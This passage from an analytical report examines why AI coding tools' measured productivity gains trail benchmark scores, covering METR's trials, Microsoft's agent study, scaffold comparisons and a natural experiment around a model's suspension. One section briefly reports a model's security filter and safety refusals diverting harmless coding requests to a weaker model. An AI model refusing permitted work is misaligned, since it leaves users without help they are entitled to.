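
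### Users over months and years

Anthropic (2026) compared newer and longer-term users of Claude in a sample of conversations from February 2026. Those who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The difference was 3 points within the same kind of task, and 4 points after the analysis also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country.

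The 4-point estimate comes closest to testing the learning prediction, because it compares people using the same AI model. In the simple formula for completion time, *c* − *p*, raising the success rate *p* by 4 points would cut completion time by the same amount, about a fifth of the slowdown in METR's trial. The saving could be larger, because practised users may also spend less time instructing and checking.

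Even this difference may not come from learning. Early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, people who found Claude useless may have left, and Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded. A Pragmatic Engineer survey of about 200 software engineers found signs of similar dropout. Engineers without more than six months' experience using AI tools were more likely to view them negatively, and non-users often said they had tried a tool and stopped because it disappointed them.

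Studies that track developers over time avoid some of these problems, but they often measure productivity poorly. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice. In the second survey, people whose main concern was depending on the tools reported the largest productivity gains. This could mean that they had become worse at working without AI, or that they used it more. *Evolving with AI* (2026) used logs from code editors, which showed that both AI users and non-users typed more characters over time. Practice with AI can't explain the rise among non-users, and typing is an odd measure of productivity when a tool can write the code.

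*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) describes two studies of actual output. In one, 39 developers at a single company showed no change in the number of commits over two years. In the other, commits and lines of code rose at first in open-source projects that adopted Cursor, but the increase faded in the second month and disappeared by the third. With a learning curve, gains should grow as developers gain experience, although less enthusiastic users who joined later may have pulled down the average.

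*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) uses a much larger dataset, covering 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks in 2025. It found that engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks without it, at similar levels of coding time. Using Copilot in programs such as Word and Outlook predicted almost no difference, so general enthusiasm for AI in busy weeks is unlikely to explain the result. But heavy use in a given week doesn't show that engineers were getting better at using the tool. Researchers could use the same records to help test for learning by comparing equally heavy use early and late in the year, though they would also have to account for changes in the models.

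### Better scaffolds with the same model

Developers in METR's trial used Cursor's agent on 55% of the AI-allowed issues and its chat on 48%. Normal use of these features rarely took more than a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A scaffold that used more tokens could have run many attempts in parallel and had another model pick the best, but the trial did not test this. Becker and colleagues note that earlier studies found gains with tools that also used few tokens, so low token use can't explain why their result differed.

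Slow responses could explain only part of the slowdown. Developers spent 4% of their time waiting for the model, and without that wait the slowdown would have been about 14% instead of 19%. The full effect may have been larger, because people get distracted while they wait. Anthony thinks they sometimes spend half an hour on social media when a response takes 30 seconds.

Researchers have since run many experiments that change the scaffold, also called a harness, and keep the model fixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects examples where the scaffold mattered a great deal, including the first two comparisons in the table. The third comes from *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) and the fourth from *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026).

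| Model held fixed | What changed | Better result | Worse result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-agent or HAL Generalist | 68% | 34% |
| GPT-5, medium setting | SWE-agent or HAL Generalist | 46% | 12% |
| One fixed model | Full or minimal adapter between scaffold and benchmark | 73.4% | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Two scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 57.8% | 52.1% |

The biggest score differences come from comparing a coding scaffold with a general-purpose one, or from connecting a scaffold poorly to the benchmark. Differences between competent coding scaffolds are usually much smaller. In its own experiments, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by no more than 8 percentage points, even though tokens per solved task varied by up to a factor of 40. Using more tokens does not guarantee a better score. In the Terminal-Bench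 comparison, the lower-scoring scaffold used 65 times as many input tokens.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* reports that no scaffold consistently led in its experiments and that the better choice depended on the model. It also cites results from Agents' Last Exam, where changing the scaffold moved scores by up to 4.9 points and changing the model moved them by up to 16.8.

Everyday tools also seem to have no large advantage over researchers' scaffolds. METR (2026) measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in its own default scaffolds and in the companies' products, Claude Code and Codex. The products did no better, although one of METR's scaffolds is a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. By early 2026, better scaffolding could probably add little to what these models could do alone on METR's tasks.

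A scaffold can help a person without raising the pass rate, for example by shortening the wait or making the output easier to check. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, but that the model Kimi K3 used half as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. Only studies with human users can show how much these differences matter at work.

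*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared a coding agent with a copilot, a tool that assists through chat or code suggestions. The agent reduced participants' effort and helped with some tasks they might not otherwise have finished, though they still had trouble understanding what it was doing. Participants benefited from the agent even though they regularly used copilots and had more practice with them, which favours the immature-tools explanation over the learning-curve one. Three of the four authors had ties to All Hands AI, a company that makes a coding agent.

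### Microsoft's command-line agents

In early 2026, many Microsoft engineers started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, command-line agents that take typed instructions and then edit files and run commands largely on their own. The engineers had already had Copilot in their code editors for years, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues measured what the agents added to existing AI tools, although the study did not hold the underlying models fixed.

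The main analysis covers engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January and had recently merged at least two pull requests. A statistical model predicted how many pull requests they would have merged without the agents, based on 461 days of earlier data and the output of engineers who never used them. Over the next 115 days, the adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). If pull request size and working hours stayed the same, each pull request took 19% less time.

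As a check, the researchers ran the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025. The estimated effect was −1.1%, with an interval that included zero, so the method did not find a gain where none was expected. But engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and the estimate would also include the effect of any other change that affected only adopters in early 2026, such as a product launch.

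The gain did not grow with practice. It was 29.4% in February and 20.0% across March and April, with widely overlapping intervals. This makes a brief novelty effect unlikely, but it does not support a steep learning curve. Engineers may have learned most of what they needed in the first few weeks, or four months may be too short to see the benefits of long practice.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with and without the agents. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50.1% more in weeks when they used one on at least five days. The researchers do not treat these differences as causal, because people may use agents more in weeks with easier tasks.

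The gains also differed by tool. Among engineers who used only one of the agents, output was 24.9% higher in weeks with Copilot CLI and 11.4% higher in weeks with Claude Code, even though developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code for this kind of work. Engineers may have used the two for different tasks. Copilot CLI may also suit Microsoft's way of working better, since Microsoft owns GitHub. If so, a tool's value depends partly on how well it fits a particular company, which a public benchmark would not measure.

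Agents also change how waiting affects productivity. In a survey, one senior developer said a coding job often took 5 to 10 clarifying prompts, with each round lasting 10 to 15 minutes. That adds up to between 50 minutes and two and a half hours, far more than the few minutes METR's developers spent waiting on an issue. But this developer could attend meetings or review code during that time, whereas a 20-second wait is too short for much else.

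Colleagues may have helped engineers start using Copilot CLI. An engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager already used it, though this could also be because similar people work together. Engineers who had used Copilot in their editors were more likely to try Copilot CLI but less likely to keep using it, perhaps because they had a familiar alternative.

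This is the best evidence so far that newer tools raise output, but merged pull requests do not measure the value of the work. The authors also work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools.

### Separating practice, tools and models

New tools often arrive alongside new models, and both keep changing as users gain experience. METR's late-2025 follow-up included ten developers from the first trial. AI cut their completion time by 18% (confidence interval −38% to +9%), whereas it had slowed the original group by 19%. By the follow-up, the developers had more practice, the models were newer, and agents such as Claude Code and Codex were more common. Any of these changes could explain the improvement, and selection problems also made METR distrust the estimate.

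Benchmark data have the same problem when each model runs in only one scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed 166 benchmark runs and at first attributed 38% of the variation in ability to scaffolds and 53% to models. But 93 models had run in only one scaffold, and 39 scaffolds had run only one model, so the data could not reliably separate their effects. When the analysis included only models tested in several scaffolds and scaffolds tested with several models, the scaffolds' share fell to 14% and the models' rose to 81%. The remaining 5% depended on which model was paired with which scaffold.

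A scaffold can still improve results as much as several months of model progress. If ability is measured on a log-odds scale, as is usual in this kind of analysis, a scaffold one standard deviation above average multiplies the odds of success by about 2.5. If the time-horizon curve has a β of 1, the time horizon grows by the same factor, which would take about five months of model progress at the current pace.

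A trial to separate these causes would have to keep the model version fixed. Researchers could randomly assign each task to an older or newer scaffold, and give a random half of the developers long training beforehand. Every task would allow AI, so developers unwilling to work without it could still take part, and any loss of unaided skill would not affect the comparison.

If completion times varied as much as in METR's first trial, researchers would need about 1,100 issues for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference between two scaffolds. That is feasible, since METR's follow-up collected more than 800 tasks. Measuring the effect of training would require many more developers, because each developer is either trained or not, and a few unusually fast ones could distort the comparison. Repeating the trial with a second model would show whether practice with one model carries over to the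 next.

If inexperience or poor tools cause the gap, benchmark trends can still accurately reflect what models can do. Suppose people always need six months to learn to use a new model well, so their work reflects what models could do six months earlier. Their usable time horizon is then a little over half of the latest model's if horizons double every seven months, but less than a third if they double every 3.6 months. Faster progress makes the gap look larger even though the delay is the same.

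The delay would grow if new models kept arriving before people had learned to use the old ones, or if firms took longer to reorganise around each new model than the last. Productivity would then rise more slowly than benchmark scores, even if the benchmarks measured the models' progress correctly.

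## Who and what the studies leave out

A field study's results can be accurate for its participants but misleading about everyone else. Researchers may have picked a setting where AI is unusually unhelpful. People who are keen on AI may refuse to join a trial that makes them do some of their work without it. Those who do join may leave out the tasks they would least like to do without AI.

Readers can usually see what setting a study used, but it is harder for them to detect who refused to take part or which tasks participants withheld. Refusals and withheld tasks probably both become more common as AI improves, so they could make productivity gains seem to stall while benchmark scores keep rising.

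### Settings where AI helps least

AI's effect depends on who uses it. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites a study in which customer-support agents became 14 to 15% more productive on average, but novices gained 34%.

METR's early-2025 trial, which found a 19% slowdown, used developers who knew their projects very well. At least one of them had little chance to practise with AI. Domenic, a participant who works on Google's Chrome browser, writes that company policy ruled out tools such as Cursor and Claude Code at work, which left only weekend side projects for practice. According to AI Engineer's summary of a talk by Becker, the trial also excluded the longest issues. That probably made the models of early 2025 look better, because they mostly failed at long tasks. With current agents, the same rule could leave out some of the largest time savings.

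Trials that use developers' own work also tend to be small, so a few unusual participants can change the result. Murphy-Hill and colleagues mention one with 19 participants, in which AI resolved only about half the tasks.

A 2026 reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates how much a change of setting could alter the result. It assumes that results vary between studies as much as they do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, a repeat of the early-2025 trial could find anything from a 55% cut in completion time to a 193% increase, even if AI had not improved. Most of the width of that range comes from the assumed variation between trials, which a single trial cannot measure.

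### METR's second trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a more varied set of projects, some smaller, newer or less mature. As before, developers described each task before METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for it. METR had cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50.

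| Group | Change in completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that present the 18% as a newly established productivity boost, because METR considers the data unreliable.

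The new developers worked on more varied projects than the returning ones but saved less time. If the first trial's setting had been the main reason for its result, they should have saved more. The difference is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance, but the trial doesn't support the idea that the setting explains the earlier result.

The evidence that AI's effect improved is stronger than the evidence that it saves any particular amount of time. Developers took 19% longer with AI than without it in the first trial, and 18% less time in the second. The ratio of time with AI to time without it therefore fell by 31% (0.82/1.19 ≈ 0.69). If the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for that fall would run from about 5% to 50%. However, six of the original 16 developers are missing from the second trial, and including them might have changed the result.

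### Why METR distrusts the estimate

More developers than before told METR that they did not want to do half of their work without AI, which made it harder to recruit and keep participants. One developer from the first trial wanted to help with the new one but added, "I really like using AI!" The new trial therefore lacks many of the developers who expect the most from AI.

Among developers who joined, 30% to 50% told METR in surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If METR had disallowed AI on such an issue, this developer would have earned $900 for the 18 extra hours at the new rate of $50 an hour, or $2,700 at the old rate of $150. METR thinks selection increased mainly because developers expected more of AI, but that the pay cut probably contributed.

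Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when METR disallowed AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose each condition has ten tasks, eight that take two hours each without AI and two that take ten hours each. With AI, the short tasks take 1.8 hours each and the long ones take three. AI then cuts the average from 3.6 hours to 2.04, a 43% reduction. But if developers abandon the two long tasks when they can't use AI, the average for finished tasks without AI drops to two hours, and AI seems to make the work 2% slower. Adjusting for how long developers expected each task to take would correct part of this error, but not the part caused by tasks that turned out to be longer than expected.

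Agents also made time harder to record, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. A developer might run two agents and finish two tasks in an hour, each of which would have taken an hour by hand. Recording a full hour for each task would hide the fact that the work took half the time. Recording only the minutes of active attention could exaggerate the saving, because it leaves out the time lost switching between tasks.

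Developers also reported differences in the finished work, such as code quality or the amount of documentation and tests. The recorded times understate AI's benefit if developers wrote more tests when they used it, and overstate the benefit if the code was worse. Some developers had started choosing different kinds of tasks to suit their agents, so the time saved on those tasks may not reflect the value of the extra work.

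METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on AI's effect on these developers, because the missing people and tasks are those for which AI was expected to save the most time. Selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the effect has grown since early 2025, but it is more confident about the direction. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration".

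The argument for a lower bound depends on developers knowing roughly where AI saves time. In the first trial, they were badly wrong about the average saving but had some idea of which issues suited AI. Refusing to work without AI shows only that developers prefer having it, perhaps because the work takes less effort. Another developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber, which could describe a large time saving, a dislike of walking, or both. Random error could also have raised the estimate, even if selection lowered it.

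### How much the withheld tasks could matter

A simple calculation shows how far withheld tasks could change the result. Let *w* be the share of unaided working hours that the withheld tasks would take, *a* the reduction in completion time on those tasks, and *b* the reduction on the tasks developers submitted. The reduction across all the work is

w × a + (1 − w) × b

Suppose the withheld tasks would take 30% of developers' hours without AI, and AI cuts the time they take by 80%. If the remaining tasks take 4% less time, as they did for METR's new developers, total time falls by 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 4%, or about 27%. The trial would have found a 4% saving, when the true saving was nearly seven times as large.

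Nobody measured the 30% or the 80%, so the next table varies them.

| Withheld share of unaided hours | Reduction on withheld tasks | Reduction on submitted tasks | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 4% | 12% |
| 30% | 80% | 4% | 27% |
| 50% | 80% | 4% | 42% |
| 30% | 40% | 4% | 15% |
| 30% | 12% | 4% | 6% |
| 30% | 80% | 18% | 37% |

METR's "30% to 50%" is the share of developers who withheld at least some tasks. The share of work withheld, *w*, could be much smaller. If 40% of developers each withheld tasks that made up a fifth of their hours, and everyone worked the same number of hours, *w* would be 8% and the total reduction about 10%.

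The share of tasks withheld would not measure how much work the trial missed, because withheld tasks may be unusually long. A developer who submits ten two-hour tasks and withholds one 20-hour task withholds 9% of the tasks but half of the hours. METR would need to ask developers to list everything they worked on, including what they kept out of the trial, and estimate how long each task would take without AI.

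Selection could therefore hide a substantial gain, but it could hide a very large one only if developers withheld most of their work. Assuming the same 80% and 4% time savings, halving total time would require withheld tasks to make up about 61% of the hours the work would take without AI. That share is hard to reconcile with METR's view that selection affects a minority of tasks, although the formula leaves out developers who refused to take part at all.

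The effect on the trend may be more important. If the share of tasks that developers withheld grew from 10% to 30% between two trials, and submitted tasks took 4% less time in both, the true time saving across all tasks would rise from 12% to 27%, but the measured saving would stay at 4%. Anyone comparing the two trials with benchmark scores would find a gap between the trends caused entirely by which tasks developers chose to submit.

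### Differences within METR's data

The tasks that developers submitted offer some evidence about the ones they withheld. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) used METR's published data to look for larger time savings among particular tasks and developers. Across the whole sample, AI cut completion time by about 6%. Combining METR's estimates for returning and new developers, weighted by precision, gives the same figure, with an interval of roughly −17% to +5%.

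TFD then looked separately at tasks where the developer had predicted, before random assignment, that AI would save at least an hour. Completion time fell by 12% on those tasks and by 5% on the others. The direction of this difference supports METR's argument that withheld tasks would have shown larger savings. But AI can save an hour only on a task that would otherwise take more than an hour, so the comparison is partly between long and short tasks. TFD also tried several cut-offs and chose one that favoured a large difference.

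A second model estimated a separate effect for each developer. The average reduction was 7%, and the highest for any one developer was 25%. Picking the highest of 57 estimates favours people who were lucky as well as those who are good at using AI, although the model limits this bias by pulling each estimate towards the average.

To gauge roughly what was missing, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that these resembled the best in the data. This raised the estimated reduction to 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured large savings. It gave no uncertainty estimate for the 20% figure and did not present it as a best guess.

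That 20% is close to the 27% in the worked example, but the assumptions behind it are different. TFD assumed a lot of missing work and a moderate benefit from AI on it, while the worked example assumed less missing work and a huge benefit. Even the developers' most promising submitted tasks showed a reduction of only 12%, far from 80%. If the withheld tasks were like those, leaving them out would barely change the result. The case for a large hidden gain depends on tasks like the 20-hour issue being common, and we can't tell from METR's data how common they are, because developers left them out.

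### Trials that would limit selection

If selection explains the small gains, measured time savings should grow when researchers make it harder for developers to refuse to take part or withhold tasks. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, in which more people would follow the rules. Researchers could also randomise the pay. It would be direct evidence of selection if developers paid $150 an hour submitted more of their AI-friendly tasks and showed larger time savings than developers paid $50. Equal savings would be evidence against selection, unless even the higher rate was too low to change what people submitted.

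Another option is to take tasks from a project's existing list of issues, so that developers cannot choose what to withhold. Researchers would also need to record the hours people spend on tasks they abandon.

METR has also considered randomising by developer, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but even more AI enthusiasts would refuse to take part, because they might have to work entirely without AI. The results would also be less precise.

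A trial can avoid banning AI use by giving some people access and placing no restrictions on the others. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) did this with quantitative social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. According to *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026), 400 of the 960 researchers received two months of a paid plan that includes Claude Code. After six months, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group and submitted or posted 3.5% more papers. The interval for the difference in papers ran from −6.4% to +14.5%, but six months is a short time in academic publishing.

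The control group could also use AI, so nobody had to give it up to join the trial. In the group with free access, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. Because this difference is so small, the trial measures the effect of offering a tool more than the effect of using one. It also excluded enthusiasts by design, as Anthropic separately followed the 248 researchers who already used coding agents.

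Researchers can also have every participant use AI, as METR did when it compared two models in its November 2026 pilot. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing engineers who use the latest AI on tasks with estimated unaided times, such as building a basic JavaScript interpreter, estimated at 80 hours. Fifty tasks averaging one hour each would cost around $10,000 per new model.

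An error in the estimated unaided times would distort the size of the saving. But if researchers kept the same tasks and estimates, the error would cancel out when they compared one model with the next, so this design is better for measuring how the saving changes than how large it is. Its weakness is the choice of tasks. Writing a new interpreter requires no knowledge of an old codebase, and *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* points out that assigned tasks cannot show whether developers get more of their own work done.

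METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research updates, includes no rerun of the developer trial up to mid-November 2026. Bowley doubts that an effective controlled trial is still practical now that everyone uses AI. Company records avoid the bias that arises when developers choose whether to join a trial and which tasks to submit. Using records from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) that coding productivity rose by more than software output, so selection into trials cannot be the whole explanation.

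### When selection exaggerates the gains

Selection can also make AI look more useful than it is. If developers choose tasks that suit their agents, as some did in METR's second trial, the measured time savings may be larger than the savings on the rest of their work. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is even more likely to mislead, because the two groups may have differed before anyone used AI.

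Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), the survey that preceded its trial, shows how large such differences can be. Regular users of coding agents posted about 75% more working papers over six months than other researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage. They started about 10% more empirical projects but did not submit more papers to journals. Users were more likely to work at top universities, and Anthropic warned that they might already have been more productive.

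Faisal reports that early adopters posted 27% more papers than other researchers and that an automated grader rated their work 0.28 standard deviations higher. In the randomised trial, researchers given access posted 3.5% more papers, and quality was no better. The upper end of the interval for that increase was 14.5%, well below 27%. Some of the difference may be a benefit of longer practice and heavier use, but a company that credited all 27% to the tool would probably expect far too much from giving it to everyone else.

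## When a stronger model was withdrawn and restored

Developers can refuse to join a trial, but they could not opt out when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US government told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both for every customer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July. For those 19 days, developers who had started using it had to go back to weaker models, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, but nobody had to work without AI.

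In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Yining Hua of Harvard University treats the suspension as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes one thing for some people and not for others. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, 10.8 points more than Opus 4.8. The developers and their projects stayed the same while the model changed, so this is the most direct test so far of whether developers finish more work with a higher-scoring model.

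### Separating the model from everything else

Hua searched public GitHub for pull requests that Claude Code helped write and whose descriptions named the model. The main outcome is the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days. The treated group is 297 developers who opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 in the model's first three days. The control group is 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5.

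Comparing Fable 5 users before and during the suspension would not isolate the effect of losing the model. If their merge rate fell from 94% to 91%, the lost model might explain the drop, but so might a holiday or a fault at GitHub. If the control group's rate also fell, from 93% to 91% over the same dates, something that affected everyone probably caused 2 of the 3 points, which leaves 1 point for the model. Researchers call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts one group's change from the other's. It assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the suspension.

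Hua divided the period into four phases and left out the days just after each switch, when developers might still have been submitting code written with the previous model.

| Phase | Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Share of treated group's pull requests naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 26 May to 9 June | Not yet released | – |
| Available | 9 to 12 June | Available | 82.3% |
| Suspended | 15 to 30 June | Unavailable | 0.9% |
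| Restored | 2 to 15 July | Available | 26.9% |

The main estimate is the average merge rate in the two phases with Fable 5 minus the rate during the suspension, adjusted for each developer's usual merge rate and for daily changes shared by all developers.

Other data in the study show why it matters to compare developers with themselves. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, projects merged 91.7% of the pull requests naming Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those naming Fable 5, so a leaderboard based on merge rates would have ranked the weaker model first. Most of this gap came from who used each model and in which projects. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

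### A small difference with a wide interval

The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 than during the suspension (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). As a check, Hua compared the suspension with the weeks before the release. Fable 5 was unavailable in both periods, so the difference should be close to zero. It was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is consistent with zero but further from it than the main estimate.

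Hua repeated the analysis with other samples, outcomes and weightings, and the estimates ranged from −0.1 to +3.7 points. Only one was statistically significant, which could easily be chance given the number of checks. Most estimates were above 3 points when Hua limited the influence of the most prolific developers. In the restored phase, a single developer with a custom footer wrote more than a quarter of the treated group's pull requests. A typical developer may therefore have gained a little more than the main estimate, though the estimates that limit prolific developers' influence are also less precise.

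It is tempting to conclude that an 11-point lead on the benchmark was worth almost nothing at work. A rough calculation, which is not in Hua's paper, shows why the suspension cannot establish that. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 failed 30.8% of the tasks and Fable 5 failed 20.0%, a reduction of

(30.8 − 20.0) / 30.8 ≈ 35%

Before the release, 7.3% of the treated group's pull requests did not merge within seven days. If Fable 5 had prevented the same 35% of those failures, the merge rate would have risen by 0.35 × 7.3, or about 2.6 points, which is well inside Hua's interval.

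The main comparison should show a gain smaller than 2.6 points, because developers did not use Fable 5 for everything when they had it. The share of pull requests naming Fable 5 averaged 54 points higher in the two phases with access than during the suspension. The expected gain from access is therefore 0.54 × 2.6, or 1.4 points, the same as Hua's estimate. The interval is so wide that the exact match is luck, but the data fit a full transfer of the benchmark gain at least as well as they fit no gain. For a pull request that used Fable 5, Hua estimates a change of +2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0).

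Hua does not compare benchmark points with merge-rate points because the tasks and starting levels differ. The calculation assumes that pull requests stay unmerged because the model failed, but a developer may have changed plans. The calculation is mainly useful for showing how small an effect the study would need to detect.

The study has less data for this than the group of 297 suggests. Of the 253 treated developers who opened any pull requests during the suspension, only 84 opened one that credited Claude. Hua also found that only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in the description. Pull requests that name the model are merged about as often as those that don't, but they may come from people with unusual working habits.

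### The model that came back

Many developers did not return to Fable 5 in July. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, and until 7 July subscribers could use at most half of their weekly limit on Fable 5. These developers may have saved Fable 5 for particular tasks.

The restored model also differed from the withdrawn version. According to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, a new security filter sent more harmless coding and debugging requests to Opus 4.8. On APEX-SWE, Mercor's own software benchmark, Fable 5 scored 54.8%, roughly 10 points less than in June, so its lead over Opus 4.8 fell from about 20 points to 9.5. The period after the model's return therefore tests a smaller improvement than the three days in June did.

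The size of the original lead also depends on the benchmark. Hua notes that Fable 5 led by 6.4 points on SWE-bench Verified but only 1.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, where one run in five fell back to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a lead of 3.5% on Artificial Analysis's index of many benchmarks, which included Opus 4.8's answers where Fable 5 had refused. A developer whose requests often triggered the filter got less than an 11-point improvement, so a small effect on their work would be consistent with the benchmarks.

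### Five upgrades with tighter intervals

Hua also followed 1,208 developers through five ordinary upgrades between April and September 2026, comparing pull requests made with the old model in the week before each release to those made with the new model in the week after. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points on average (−1.9 to +0.2). The table also shows the reduction in benchmark failures, calculated from the scores Anthropic reported.

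| Upgrade | SWE-Bench Pro score | Reduction in benchmark failures | Change in merge rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 53.4% to 64.3% | 23% | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 64.3% to 69.2% | 14% | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 69.2% to 79.2% | 32% | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 79.2% to 89.9% | 51% | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 63.2% to 81.3% | 49% | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |

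If we weight the upgrades by precision, as Hua did, the new models failed about 28% fewer benchmark tasks. Before the upgrades, 5% of these developers' pull requests were not merged. Preventing 28% of those failures would have raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, but the upper end of Hua's interval is +0.2. The upgrades are therefore evidence against a full transfer of the benchmark gain, which we could not rule out from the suspension.

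They are weaker evidence about cause, however, because developers chose when to switch and their work changed at the same time. The share of their pull requests made in their own repositories rose from 64% to 75%. Adjusting for this shift left the estimate at −0.9, but the shift could have come with other changes that nobody recorded. From 16 to 20 April, in the week after the release of Opus 4.7, a fault in Claude Code also lowered quality.

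Merge rates also fell slightly after the releases among developers who stayed on another model, which gives some idea of what would have happened anyway. Subtracting their change gives an estimate of −1.1 points (−3.1 to +0.9), and this range still excludes a gain of 1.4. When Hua gave each developer equal weight, the estimate was 0.0 (−2.5 to +2.5), a range that includes 1.4. The evidence against a proportional gain is therefore fairly good for the average pull request but poor for the typical developer.

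A better model might instead help people finish more pull requests. Developers who switched had 2.4% more merged per week than those who did not, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. If hours and the size of pull requests stayed the same, each one took about 2% less time, with a range from 9% less to 5% more. Anthropic released five new versions of Opus between February and September. Five gains of 2.4% would compound to 13%, and five of 10.2% to 63%, so Hua's data are consistent with either a year of stagnation or a year of rapid growth in output.

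### What a merge can't show

Merge rates had little room to rise. In the week before an upgrade, 84% of the developers who later switched had all their pull requests merged, so a better model could not have raised their rate. Hua therefore looked at developers with at least one unmerged pull request. Their merge rate changed by −1.3 points (−6.9 to +4.3) compared with similar developers who did not switch, an interval too wide to show whether switching raised or lowered the rate. Merging within an hour, which started at about 77%, did not become more common either.

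The high rates are less surprising given that developers mostly merged their own pull requests. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, developers had merged their own work in 95% of the merges, and 90% of the sample had no approval from any other account. Half of the merges came within about half an hour. A merge in these data mostly means that the developer was satisfied, whereas METR's maintainers judged other people's code without knowing which model wrote it. If newer models write code that reviewers find easier to accept, that improvement would mostly not show up in Hua's study.

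Automated checks, such as the tests and builds that GitHub runs on a pull request, are more informative because they had more room to improve. About 19% of pull requests with such checks had at least one failure, so a 28% cut in failures would have lowered that share by about five points. The share changed by +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0) after the upgrades, which rules out a reduction of more than 1.4 points. This is probably the strongest evidence in the study that the benchmark gains did not carry over in full. But checks can fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as an unreliable test, and agents often run the tests and fix the code before opening a pull request.

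Comparing different people would again have been misleading. The overall share of pull requests with a failed check dropped from 22.8% to 11.0% after the release of Opus 5, but Hua found that the drop came from a change in which developers were opening pull requests.

Problems that surface after a merge are harder to study. Developers reverted 17 of the treated group's 5,878 merged pull requests within 30 days, and the rate was 0.30% for both models. This low rate is weak evidence about quality, since most people fix a fault with another change instead of undoing the first.

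The study also doesn't measure working time. GitHub records when a developer opens a pull request, but not how long they spent instructing the agent, checking its work or starting over. The treated developers opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it, so losing Fable 5 did not visibly reduce their output. They might have worked longer hours to keep up, or they might have needed no extra time.

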